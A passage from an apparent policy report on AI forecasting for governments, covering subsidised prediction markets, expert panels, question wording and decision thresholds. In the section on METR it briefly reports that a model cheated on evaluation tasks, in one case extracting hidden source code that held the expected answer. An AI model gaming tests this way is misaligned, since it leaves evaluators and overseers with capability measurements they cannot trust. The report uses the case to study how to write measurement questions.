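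A limit on each person's stake restricts the people who correct the price as well as those who distort it. The Iowa Electronic Markets capped positions at $500. In August 2004, their contract on Bush winning the popular vote averaged 52 cents, while a similar one on Tradesports averaged about 46. Traders could have profited from the gap, but the cap kept the possible profit too small to justify much effort. A better protection would be to publish the amount of money needed to move the price by five points. At *b* = $1,000 and a price of 50%, that amount is $105, and an official who saw it next to the forecast would probably treat the forecast with suitable caution. A separate panel on the same questions would give traders an independent figure to compare with the price, as Metaculus did for some of the Manifold markets.

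### When the trader works for the laboratory

An employee of an AI company may already know that its unreleased model has passed the hacking test. On an ordinary exchange, people can be so afraid of trading against someone like her that nobody trades.

An automated market maker changes this, because it keeps trading no matter who is on the other side. At *b* = $1,000, the employee can push the price from 50% to 99% and make $683, nearly all of it from the sponsor. In a sense, the sponsor has got what it paid for, since the government learns the result before the company announces it, and $683 is little to pay for several weeks' warning of a dangerous capability.

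Outsiders still have a reason to leave the market. Suppose an independent expert thinks the chance is 30% and sees a price of 60%. If company staff can trade, the difference may mean only that they know more than she does, so she has little reason to trade on her own research. The price could then be very informative if an employee has traded and nearly worthless otherwise, and readers wouldn't know whether one had.

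The employee is probably also breaking a promise of confidentiality to her employer, and a government that paid her for it would be encouraging leaks. This seems a poor way to learn about dangerous capabilities when a government could require companies to report them. The subsidy would also go mostly to information that is about to become public anyway, since an employee who wants her money soon will prefer a question that resolves next month.

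Some insiders can decide the outcome as well as know it. A manager might delay a release or keep a test score unpublished, and the organisation that runs the test could change how it marks the answers. At *b* = $1,000, few people would risk their jobs for the profit. But a subsidy large enough to make research worthwhile would also reward cheating. At *b* = $144,000, a trader who moved the price from 50% to 99% would earn more than $98,000 if the outcome happened.

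A government market should therefore at least exclude the people who write, run or mark the tests. It also seems best to exclude AI company employees from real-money questions about their own employer, and to ask for their opinions through a panel instead, where they would have to declare their interests. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, because an employee could pass inside information to a friend. Smaller stakes and verified identities would reduce the temptation but not remove it.

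### Existing markets and a proposal to subsidise them

The AI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket are of little use as a starting point, because most of the money is on leaderboards. The $25 million in volume that Asterisk counted also isn't comparable to a subsidy, since traders can exchange the same few thousand dollars many times without anybody learning much. If $25 million were set aside for an automated market maker's losses, it would cover 36,000 questions at *b* = $1,000.

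Manifold has a wider range of AI questions because users write and settle most of them, including the one on the Millennium Prize Problems. But this also means that the resolution criteria may be vague and the person who decides the outcome may have no particular standing. A government could reuse the best questions, but it would need an independent body to settle them.

On Manifund, Fradkin and Karger proposed a four-month, $250,000 pilot to address these gaps. Each contract would have a main data source and a fallback, rules for revisions and cancellation, and worked examples of how it would settle. None of the money would go to traders. The same $250,000 would cover the largest possible loss on 360 questions at *b* = $1,000, so at this scale writing good questions may well cost more than subsidising them.

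The proposal does not settle how to pay the subsidy. Besides automated market makers, it lists staged prizes and payments to professional traders who keep offering to both buy and sell at close prices. Such payments would suit an exchange like Kalshi, where people trade with one another, but professionals can withdraw their offers just when important news arrives. An automated market maker continues to offer trades at those times, and its sponsor knows the largest possible loss in advance. The proposal also raises the possibility of barring employees of leading AI companies from trading.

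If all of the roughly $10 million for the full project went to covering losses on a hundred questions that opened at 50%, *b* would be about $144,000. The engineer would then earn almost $12,000 on average for her correction from 50% to 70%, which is enough to pay for serious research. At the same *b*, someone who correctly lowered the market's estimate of a disaster from 1% to 0.5% would earn only $223 on average.

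## How should an expert panel on AI be chosen, questioned and combined?

A government can pay a specialist to spend a week studying an unlikely disaster, whatever she concludes, which a market can't do at a reasonable cost. But a panel's organiser has to decide things that a market leaves to its traders, including who takes part and how to turn their answers into one number. The safest design is probably a mixed panel whose members answer alone, read one another's reasons and answer again. The organiser should fix in advance the formula for combining the answers, and publish their spread as well as the combined number.

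### Who should be on the panel

AI researchers know the technology, but they may not know whether a new capability would cause harm. A panel asked about AI and epidemics also needs virologists, and one asked about attacks on hospitals needs people who run hospital networks. Superforecasters rarely know these subjects in depth, but they have forecasting records that others can check.

The mix of experts and forecasters on a panel can change its average forecast. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran a workshop on whether the US government would lead the project that builds the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Participants had to assume that an American developer would build such a system by the end of 2035. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that five AI policy experts gave an average probability of 40% and six professional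 forecasters gave 28%. The average for all eleven was 34%. Replacing one forecaster with a typical expert would have raised it by about a percentage point.

With so few people, the gap may only reflect who accepted the invitation. The experts also gave a higher chance than the forecasters (53% against 40%) that the military or the intelligence agencies would control such a project. Several of the experts had worked for those agencies, so they may have known more about the government's role, or they may have overrated it, much as the experts in the 2022 tournament expected faster progress in their own fields. A panel's organizers should therefore set the size of each group before inviting anyone, and report the groups separately.

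The organisers listed 82 authors, think-tank staff and former officials, some of whom they found through their own contacts. They scored each person on knowledge of government, knowledge of AI and forecasting record, then invited 26, of whom 11 came. Scoring makes the choice less arbitrary, but a list drawn partly from the organisers' contacts will tend to contain people who think like them. A government could reduce this problem by drawing names at random from a published list, such as recent authors at the main AI conferences.

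Company staff are the hardest case because their employers have a stake in the answers. It seems best to let them forecast, make them declare their employer and shareholdings, and publish the combined figure with and without their answers. Academics and campaigners should also declare their interests, since a researcher whose grants depend on concern about AI risk has a stake in the answers.

When members leave a panel between surveys, the change in its average can look like a change of opinion. Suppose half of a panel of 100 puts some risk at 30% and the other half at 10%, for an average of 20%. If half of the less worried members leave, the average rises to 23% although nobody has changed their mind. The organiser can avoid this error by comparing only people who answered both surveys, and should also check whether those who left had given unusual answers.

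### How the Delphi method works

Most structured panels derive from the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed for military purposes. A facilitator writes the questions, and each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, often with the reasons behind the highest and lowest answers, and the experts answer again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

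Anonymity is meant to stop a famous professor or a senior official from swaying the other experts. It also gives the facilitator a lot of power because, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* explains, the experts never meet and depend on her to pass on important information. If she leaves out the best argument for a high forecast, the expert who made it may drift towards the median even though nobody has answered it. Publishing the anonymous reasons in full would make such omissions easier to detect.

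The evidence for the Delphi method is favourable but thin. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, cites work by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi groups forecast more accurately than groups with no set procedure. The evidence is mixed for groups that debate until they agree on one forecast. Each extra Delphi round adds to the cost and gives members another chance to drop out. On long-range accuracy, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) identifies only one study, a 30-year exercise on the mental health profession in the United States, and the workshop's organisers cite two. One or two studies are too few to justify much confidence in a Delphi forecast of AI in 2050.

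Japan has used the method for technology policy the longest. Daye (2018) reports that the country's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy has surveyed experts regularly since 1971, asking when particular innovations will appear, when Japanese society will adopt them and how much they will matter. The same people answer each questionnaire at least twice. The ninth survey came in 2009, an average of about one every five years. A government can evidently keep such a programme going for decades, but a panel on AI would have to meet far more often.

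### The IDEA protocol, step by step

The think tank's workshop used IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a newer version of Delphi that doesn't require consensus and, unlike classic Delphi, lets participants talk to each other. Its organisers thought that eleven people were unlikely to agree on such a complicated question, and that forcing a consensus would give a false sense of certainty.

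The organisers sent out the questions and definitions in advance. They defined a government-led project as one in which the government decides when to start and stop development and acquires the finished system. The tenfold speed-up also had a test, at least in principle, in which some research teams would work for ten weeks without modern AI, others would work for one week with the new system, and judges who didn't know which was which would compare the results.

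The workshop took three hours online, with a facilitator from RAND:

1. A professional forecaster trained the participants, especially the policy experts who were new to forecasting. They practised giving ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the Metaculus forecast on some question.
2. Each participant gave a probability, a 90% range and reasons, without seeing anyone else's.
3. The organisers revealed all the answers and reasons under pseudonyms, and participants could revise their own.
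4. The organisers showed them how often the US government had led comparable projects in the past.
5. The participants discussed their disagreements aloud.
6. They gave their final forecasts, and the organisers averaged them.

The historical data covered 35 American technologies in five groups. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of the notable AI systems, so each participant's forecast depended heavily on which comparison they preferred. Eight of the eleven participants said the data led them to raise their forecasts. The final average was still far below the 59% that the organisers' statistical tool gave when it treated all five groups as equally informative.

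The organisers concluded that the workshop had changed few minds, citing an R² of 0.9 between first and final forecasts, a measure of how well one predicts the other. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because R² would have been 1 even if everyone had raised their forecast by ten points. But the organisers also report that the changes were fairly small on average, which agrees with the experience of the 2022 tournament.

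The discussion was more useful for finding mistakes. On the question about military control, several people at first missed the instruction to assume a government-led project, so their early answers were invalid. A one-off survey would have included those answers in the average. The two participants with the lowest forecasts also became less certain, one widening her range from 2–16% to 0–35%. The organisers had split the main question into five kinds of government project, such as a consortium or a nationalised company, which let them check whether each person's five probabilities added up to their overall forecast. Ten of the eleven were within a percentage point, and the other was eight points out. These checks take almost no effort, and every panel could use them.

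A government that copied this design should separate the third and fourth steps more clearly. Participants could see one another's forecasts while they studied the historical data, so the organisers often couldn't tell whether the forecasts or the data had changed their minds. The government should also keep the group small. The organisers aimed for 6 to 12 people because larger workshops add little accuracy, though a survey that compares different kinds of expert needs many more.

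### RAND's comparison of Delphi with a crowd

RAND directly compared a Delphi workshop with the crowd on its own forecasting platform, using the platform's questions about Chinese lithography machines. The crowd answered two questions, listed in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's Lithography Leap*. The first was whether, before 2026, a Chinese organisation would produce deep-ultraviolet machines that could process at least 140 silicon wafers an hour. The second was whether, before 2030, one would produce or sell the more advanced extreme-ultraviolet machines, with a capacity of 90 wafers an hour.

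RAND published the results in May 2026 as *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the two groups named similar factors, but the Delphi group was slightly more accurate and put more stress on how little time China had.

This is very weak evidence for Delphi, because only the first deadline had passed by then. On a single question, the group that gives the lower probability scores better whenever the answer is no. If one group had said 5% and the other 10%, for example, their Brier scores would have been 0.0025 and 0.01, and nobody could tell whether the better score came from skill or a general tendency to doubt. RAND had also told the crowd that it wouldn't score these questions, which gave people less reason to work on them. The agreement about the important factors is more useful, because it suggests that a government which mainly wants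 the arguments could get them from either method and choose the cheaper one.

### Pay, scores and anonymity

*Modernizing defense through crowdsourcing* observes that Delphi panels usually put less emphasis than crowd forecasting on rewarding individual accuracy. Panels could easily reward it more, at least on questions that settle within a year or two, but a bonus for accuracy is a weaker incentive than it seems. Suppose a panel pays each member $100 per question, minus $100 times her Brier score. A member who believes an event has a 10% chance and says so can expect $91. If she carelessly says 20%, she can expect $90, and she won't spend an afternoon checking her figure to gain a dollar.

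Most of the money should therefore pay for members' time. A flat fee for each completed round, paid only if members give written reasons, would also reduce drop-out. A modest bonus for accuracy is still worthwhile because members then know that their forecasts will be checked. Private feedback may motivate them more, since experts care about their reputations and few have ever seen their forecasting scores. For questions that resolve too far in the future to score, the panel could add reciprocal scoring, though this rewards members for predicting one another's mistakes.

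The organiser needs to know who the panel members are to score them and check for conflicts of interest, but the other members and the public don't. If each member kept the same pseudonym, the others could follow that person's arguments from month to month without knowing who they were. Pseudonyms would also make it easier for an employee of an AI company to disagree with her employer. They wouldn't protect her if the panel had only two people from her company and published their answers as a separate group, so the organiser should set a minimum size for groups reported separately. Individual answers could be published years later, if members agreed to this when they joined.

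### Turning five answers into one

Suppose five members put the chance of some AI-assisted attack at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The median, or middle answer, is 10%, and the mean is 17%. An official who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean.

Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an answer of 20% becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The five odds are 0.053, 0.111, 0.111, 0.25 and 0.667. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives their geometric mean, 0.161. Converted back into a probability, this is 0.161 ÷ 1.161, or about 14%.

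The methods differ most when one member gives an extreme answer.

| Method | Original answers | If the 40% becomes 90% | If the 5% becomes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17% | 27% | 16% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 14% | 21% | 4% |

A single very confident sceptic can cut the geometric mean by more than two-thirds, and an answer of zero would reduce it to zero. This matters for AI disasters, because some people give tiny probabilities without thinking much about whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a million. The median is the hardest for a company employee or a campaigner to manipulate, but it leaves out the view of a well-informed minority. The workshop used the mean, as is standard for IDEA, and more complex statistical methods didn't give dramatically different results. For a small panel on rare harms, the mean seems a reasonable main figure,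 with the median beside it. The organiser must choose the method before seeing the answers, so that she can't pick the number she prefers.

Forecasters sometimes push the combined figure away from 50%, which they call extremizing. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each sees a different, independent piece of evidence that moves her to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen all five pieces would multiply the odds, (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, and reach almost 99%. The average is too close to 50% because each person knows only a fifth of the evidence. The usual correction raises the combined odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the panel's 14% would become 6%.

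This adjustment helps when members know different things and haven't shared them. After a Delphi or IDEA round they have already shared much of what they know, so there is less to correct. If all five people in the example had seen the same evidence, 70% would have been the right forecast. An organiser should estimate the power from the panel's own resolved questions, and use the unadjusted average until there are enough of them.

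For rare disasters, the correction can move the average in the wrong direction. Suppose such an event normally has a 1% chance, and two experts each have separate evidence that raises it to 5%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would estimate about 22%. Pushing the experts' average away from 50% with the same power of 1.5 would instead lower it from 5% to 1.2%. The average should be pushed away from the normal rate of such events, but nobody knows that rate for an AI catastrophe.

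A single number can't show how widely a panel's forecasts vary. A mean of 17% might come from five people who all said 17%, or from four who said 1% and one who said 81%. In the first case a minister has broad agreement to act on, but in the second she should find out what the fifth person knows. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers need structured disagreement more than consensus. They want panels to establish whether experts differ about facts, about theories of how AI will develop, or about values, since more data might settle a dispute about facts but not one about how much risk is acceptable.

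The published results should also include members' own ranges, but averaging them is misleading because the average leaves out how much members disagreed. The workshop's average 90% range, 11% to 61%, describes only how uncertain a typical participant was.

### LEAP as a model

LEAP is the closest existing model for a government panel on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to run it for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covered AI in science and medicine. Over four weeks, the institute collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry.

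If the full panel had 339 experts at the time, about 82% of them took part, along with nearly all of the 60 superforecasters. That is a good response rate for a monthly survey of busy people, and far better than the 2022 tournament got from its experts. The mix of experts is less convincing, because think-tank researchers were the largest group and none of the four categories was for doctors or laboratory scientists, although some members may have had that background. A health department would want to add its own specialists for a survey like this.

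Each monthly survey has a theme, and one covered AI research, company valuations and hiring, and the construction of data centres, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Members give probabilities for events, estimates of quantities such as test scores, and written reasons, which total 1.7 million words. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty, which a poll asking for one number from each expert would have missed.

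Changing the theme from survey to survey covers a lot of ground but makes trends harder to follow. The institute did not return to any question from its first survey until its eighth, in spring 2026. A government panel should ask perhaps ten core questions every quarter and use the rest of its time for new ones. It should also record the date of each answer, because an important release can come partway through a four-week survey, as happened when METR published its result for Anthropic's Mythos.

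LEAP's worst-worded question asked members what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and had to correct it. An expected share of answers can be very different from a probability. Someone certain that exactly 23% of members would choose "rapid" might see almost no chance of it being the most popular answer. Asking for a probability directly would have avoided the problem.

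Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a two-year grant of $1,071,000 that fits LEAP, though it doesn't name the panel. Divided among 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, the grant comes to about $112 a month each, before any spending on staff or public surveys. The institute may have other funding for the project, but the grant suggests that a national panel would cost perhaps a million dollars a year, a small sum for a government.

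### What official panels do instead

Governments already have several expert bodies on AI, but none of the four most prominent has to publish probabilities that anyone will score.

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which reviews the published evidence and describes where researchers disagree, without making policy recommendations. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and its main task is to summarise existing research in an annual report.

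The EU's panel has more direct influence. Under the AI Act, its members must be independent of AI developers, and they can send the European Commission's AI Office a formal alert about a general-purpose model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert is a yes-or-no judgment, so officials can act on it quickly, but they can't tell from it whether the experts thought harm was 10% or 90% likely.

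The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee consists of senior officials rather than outside scientists. Congress required it in the defence authorisation act for 2026, and the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Forecasts would clearly be useful to the committee, because its remit includes the likely path towards artificial general intelligence and what this would mean for the armed forces. Its report to Congress is due in January 2027, but the law doesn't require the report to include probabilities.

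A text that dozens of experts have agreed on is harder for a minister or a company to dismiss than a number from an anonymous survey. It can also explain how a harm might happen. But experts who must agree tend to choose wording that everyone can accept, and readers may interpret that wording very differently, as analysts did with the intelligence reports. An agreed text also makes it impossible to check later which members were right. A table of probabilities preserves the disagreement and can be scored, but it contains no argument, and officials may treat a rough guess as a measurement.

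The official bodies could publish forecasts alongside their agreed text at little cost. Before drafting starts, each member could privately answer twenty questions with deadlines in the next one to three years, and the secretariat could publish the spread of answers next to the text. Some members would refuse because a wrong forecast is more embarrassing than a vague sentence. Letting them answer under lasting pseudonyms would help. The EU panel seems the best place to begin, since the AI Office has to decide what to do about particular models and could say in advance which forecasts it wanted.

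## What should a government ask, and what can it do with the answers?

A government should start with a decision it has to make and pay only for forecasts that could change that decision. The questions are hard to write because measurements of the same AI model can differ widely. In 2026, one leading model got two very different scores on the same test, and the testers of another published three estimates of its abilities that ranged from 11 hours to more than 270.

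### From a decision to questions

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a method that Cultivate Labs developed from techniques of the US intelligence agencies. Staff start with a broad issue and list its "drivers", the things that directly influence it. For each driver, they look for "signals", events or statistics that would show where it is heading, and turn these into forecasting questions. In RAND's example about a Russian invasion of a Baltic state, the broad issue was how to position NATO's forces in Poland.

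Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to spend $20 million on protecting hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It could list four drivers of the risk: how good AI systems are at breaking into networks, how easily criminals can get them, how many hospitals run out-of-date software, and how long a hospital takes to recover. One signal of slow recovery is the number of days that emergency departments stay closed, so the ministry could ask whether, before the end of 2028, a cyberattack will close the emergency departments of at least ten hospitals for three days or more. It would learn little by asking whether AI will make cyberattacks worse, because almost everybody would say yes and nobody could settle the question.

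After collecting the forecasts, the staff combine them into a summary, a dashboard or an index. This step seems the weakest part of the method. RAND relies on managers, data analysts and specialists to judge how the answers fit together, so two teams could draw different conclusions from the same forecasts. The ministry should also ask directly for the probability of the loss that worries it, and use the smaller questions to explain why that probability changes.

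A government will soon have more questions than it can pay to have forecast. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (2026), Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, from RAND and Metaculus, select questions by how much a decision-maker would learn from the answers, which excludes questions whose answers are nearly certain. They also want the briefings to fit the policy planning cycle, since a forecast in November comes too late for a ministry that settled its budget in October.

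### How one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's best score with each of two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long sessions. With the second harness, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

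OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

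Each harness suits a different decision. A department choosing between two companies' models needs the standard harness because it tests both models the same way. A security official who wants to know what criminals could do with Astra should pay more attention to the higher score, because criminals can use OpenAI's features too.

The press quickly confused the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people, including TNW by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like improvement, from 7.8% to 62.7%, was still very large.

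Naming ARC Prize as the judge would not have prevented a dispute. A market listed on Struct about the previous version of the test required a score of 85%, set a deadline to the minute, and accepted only results that ARC Prize had confirmed. The same wording would not have settled a question about ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize confirmed both of Astra's scores, one above 85% and one below. ARC Prize's policy is now to report the two harnesses separately, so a question can specify which one counts. The question should also specify the model's reasoning setting or accept the best score at any setting, because Astra scored only 38.6% on the standard harness at medium effort.

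The rules of a test can also change while people are forecasting. This happened with the Manifold market *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, whose creator decided to use the new, more generous scoring rules because the data for the old ones weren't public. Anyone who had bet on slow progress under the old rules could reasonably have objected.

### METR's three answers

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts.

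| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. A forecasting question on whether the model's horizon was at least 24 hours would have resolved no by the standard method and yes by the other two.

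METR's standard method suits an employer, who wants to know what work the model can do without cheating. It suits a security department less well, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the testing software is close to the skill the department is worried about. The department would do better to ask about the model's time horizon and its rate of cheating separately.

A question writer should also check who controls the source. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions. In a more troubling case described by Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems, and the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when OpenAI announced a model's score. Sarma and colleagues also report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of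 its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard. A question about what the public can use should therefore specify the released version.

### Repairing a question

Here is a question that looks reasonable but would be hard to settle:

> Will AI agents be able to do a week's work on their own by the end of 2027?

It doesn't identify the kind of work, the success rate or the judge. A better version would be:

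> By 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027, will METR have published a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours for any AI system? The answer depends on METR's central estimate, which must count detected cheating as failure. If METR replaces its tests, its estimate from the new tests counts. If METR stops publishing time horizons, an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute using the same definition counts. If neither body considers its tests reliable at 40 hours on that date, the organiser cancels the question and scores nobody.

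The sentence about new tests is modeled on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which allows a successor to METR's tests if it is of comparable difficulty. Another Manifold question had no such rule. Its creator had asked how long AI systems would take to progress from tasks of 15 to 60 minutes to tasks of one to four hours, but METR began reporting a single time horizon instead. He replaced the two ranges with their geometric means, 30 minutes and two hours, and invited objections before settling on yes. The model he used as a starting point had a horizon of 29 minutes, just short of his own cutoff. That didn't affect the answer, but a government shouldn't have to improvise like this when money or a policy depends on the result.

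The repaired question ends with a cancellation rule because models may become too capable for the tests to measure. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave only about a 60% chance that a similar question for the end of 2026 would have a clear answer. Without the rule, the answer might be "no" simply because METR lacked enough long tasks. The organiser should also ask for the probability of cancellation, since a government would want to know how likely it is that AI systems can no longer be measured.

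Even the repaired question would teach the ministry little about hospitals. As a question about AI is worded more precisely, it tends to narrow to a single test, so the ministry needs several such questions alongside the one about closed emergency departments.

### When would a forecast change the decision?

Suppose a major attack would cost $2 billion, and the ministry's $20 million measure would reduce the expected loss by a quarter. If the attack is otherwise certain, the measure saves $500 million. If its probability is *p*, the average saving is *p* × $500 million, so the measure pays for itself when

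*p* > 20 ÷ 500 = 4%.

At a probability of 10%, the average saving is $50 million and the ministry gains $30 million after paying for the measure. At 2%, the saving is only $10 million and the ministry loses $10 million. (This leaves out injuries and deaths, which would lower the threshold if the ministry put a value on them.)

The ministry therefore doesn't need a very precise forecast. The panel in the previous section whose members said 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 40% would have disagreed widely, but every answer was above 4%, so it wouldn't matter whether the organiser used the mean or the median. A smaller disagreement, between 3% and 5%, would matter much more.

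The calculation also shows what a forecast is worth. Suppose officials think the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The average is 3%, so without more information they shouldn't buy the measure. If a panel could tell them which figure was right, they would buy the measure in the 5% case and gain $5 million. There is a 50% chance of that, so the advice would be worth $2.5 million on average. No real panel could be so reliable, so $2.5 million is an upper limit on what to pay. If officials were already sure that the probability was between 1% and 3%, the advice would be worth nothing for this decision.

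Officials should be as careful about the other inputs, such as how much of the loss the measure would prevent. If it prevents a tenth, the threshold rises to 10%, and if it prevents half, the threshold falls to 2%. The forecast must also cover the whole life of the measure. An annual risk of 1% is below even the 2% threshold, but over five years it adds up to 4.9%.

The same calculation can help divide a budget. The ministry could work out the average saving per dollar for each measure and fund those with the highest first. If the forecast is close to the threshold, the ministry might spend $2 million on designs and contracts now and delay the rest. Waiting makes sense only if the ministry could still install the protection before an attack.

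The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017) recommended that agencies develop systems to link outcomes to measures of their value, and organise themselves to respond when predictions change. An agency could begin cheaply with a spreadsheet listing the threshold for each planned action.

### Early warning and triggers

A ministry that decides not to buy the measure still needs to know when to reconsider. RAND's platform, then called INFER, issued alerts when a combined forecast moved sharply. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Snapshot Report Archive* lists five alerts between May 2022 and January 2023, including one on Chinese chip production. The reports gave forecasters' reasons and the relevant news, so officials could see why the forecast had moved.

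AI forecasters could track many more signals. Forecasting 50 signals every week at $8 a forecast would cost $20,800 a year. But if each forecast had a 1% chance of jumping for no good reason in a given week, officials would get about 26 false alarms a year and would soon stop reading the alerts. A human analyst should check each alert before sending it on.

A trigger goes further by committing a government in advance to act if a specified event occurs. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or automate more than half of AI research. But they advise against automatic policy changes. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people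 dispute what it means once an AI system has passed it.

Using a forecast to trigger a review seems more practical than using it to trigger a new law. For example, the ministry could promise that if the panel's forecast stays above 3% for two quarters in a row, a named official will publish a decision within 30 days. The threshold is below 4% because buying and installing equipment takes time. Requiring two quarters reduces false alarms, but an emergency such as an attack should start the review immediately.

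A government shouldn't base a trigger solely on the price in a thin market, because a company with a stake in the outcome could afford to hold the price below the trigger level. It also shouldn't rely solely on a disputed test score. If the threshold had been 24 hours, METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would have led to an argument about cheating instead of a review.

The right kind of trigger also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues want demonstrated AI capabilities to trigger security measures before companies release the systems. Help for displaced workers can wait for evidence in wages and employment, but the government has to build the programmes in advance because new benefits and training schemes take years to set up.

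### Comparing policies

A forecast of an attack doesn't show whether a particular policy would prevent it. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason officials have made so little use of forecasts. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how likely an attack is with and without a rule requiring companies to test their models.

A decision market can also estimate how a rule would affect the risk of an attack, using two conditional markets. In one, traders bet on whether an attack will happen if the government adopts the rule. In the other, they bet on whether one will happen if it doesn't. The government is supposed to compare the two prices and choose the policy with the lower risk. Once it decides, the operator cancels all the bets in the market whose condition wasn't met and refunds the money. There are few real examples. Astral Codex Ten attributes this partly to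 the nuisance of refunds and partly to gamblers' preference for sport.

Accurate prices can still lead a government to choose the wrong policy. In this invented example, the rule always reduces the chance of an attack by a quarter, but the government usually adopts it only after a warning.

| | Warning (30% chance) | No warning (70% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government adopts the rule | 90% | 10% |
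| Chance of an attack without the rule | 40% | 8% |
| Chance of an attack with the rule | 30% | 6% |

The government adopts the rule 34% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). Most of those cases follow a warning, so the chance of an attack given the rule is (0.27 × 30% + 0.07 × 6%) ÷ 0.34, or 25%. Without the rule it is (0.03 × 40% + 0.63 × 8%) ÷ 0.66, or about 9%. A minister who compared the two prices would wrongly conclude that the rule nearly triples the chance of an attack. The traders would have made no mistake, because they were asked how likely an attack was after each decision, not what effect the decision would have.

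One remedy is to ask for separate forecasts with and without a warning. After a warning, the forecasts would be 30% with the rule and 40% without it, correctly showing that the rule lowers the risk. But many kinds of news may affect both the policy and the risk. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. AI forecasters could cover them all, and Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. AI forecasters have also been weak at conditional questions.

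The government could also publish everything it knows and set a date for the decision. If traders know as much as ministers do just before the decision, the choice reveals less about the danger. This is difficult for security policy, where ministers often rely on secret intelligence. Traders would reasonably suspect that a sudden new rule was a response to secret bad news.

Randomising the decision removes the problem more reliably. The government could roll a twenty-sided die in public and, if it came up 1, toss a coin to decide whether to adopt the rule. On any other roll, ministers would decide as usual and the operator would refund every bet. Since bad news can't affect a coin toss, the prices would be 13.2% with the rule and 17.6% without it, which correctly shows the reduction of a quarter.

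This is expensive. The coin toss would lead to the wrong choice in one decision out of forty. If a wrong choice costs $30 million, as it would for the hospital measure at a probability of 10%, the average cost is $750,000 per decision. The market would also need much larger stakes, because a bet on what happens under the rule would count only one time in forty. The specialist in the section on subsidised markets needed to stake about $12,400 to earn an average of $2,000 for her research. To earn the same here, she would need to stake nearly $500,000, though she would usually get it back. A minister would also find it hard to defend leaving out a safety rule because of a coin toss, especially after an attack.

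Lotteries are much easier to justify when a government can't help everyone at once. If the ministry can protect only half the hospitals this year, it could choose them by lot, which sacrifices no protection if they are all equally at risk. It could hire testers to try to break into hospitals in both groups. The panel would forecast the difference between the groups in advance, and the trial would show who was right. This would replace some of the guesswork about how much protection $20 million buys, though it would not measure the effect on a rare $2 billion attack.

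### Have forecasts changed decisions?

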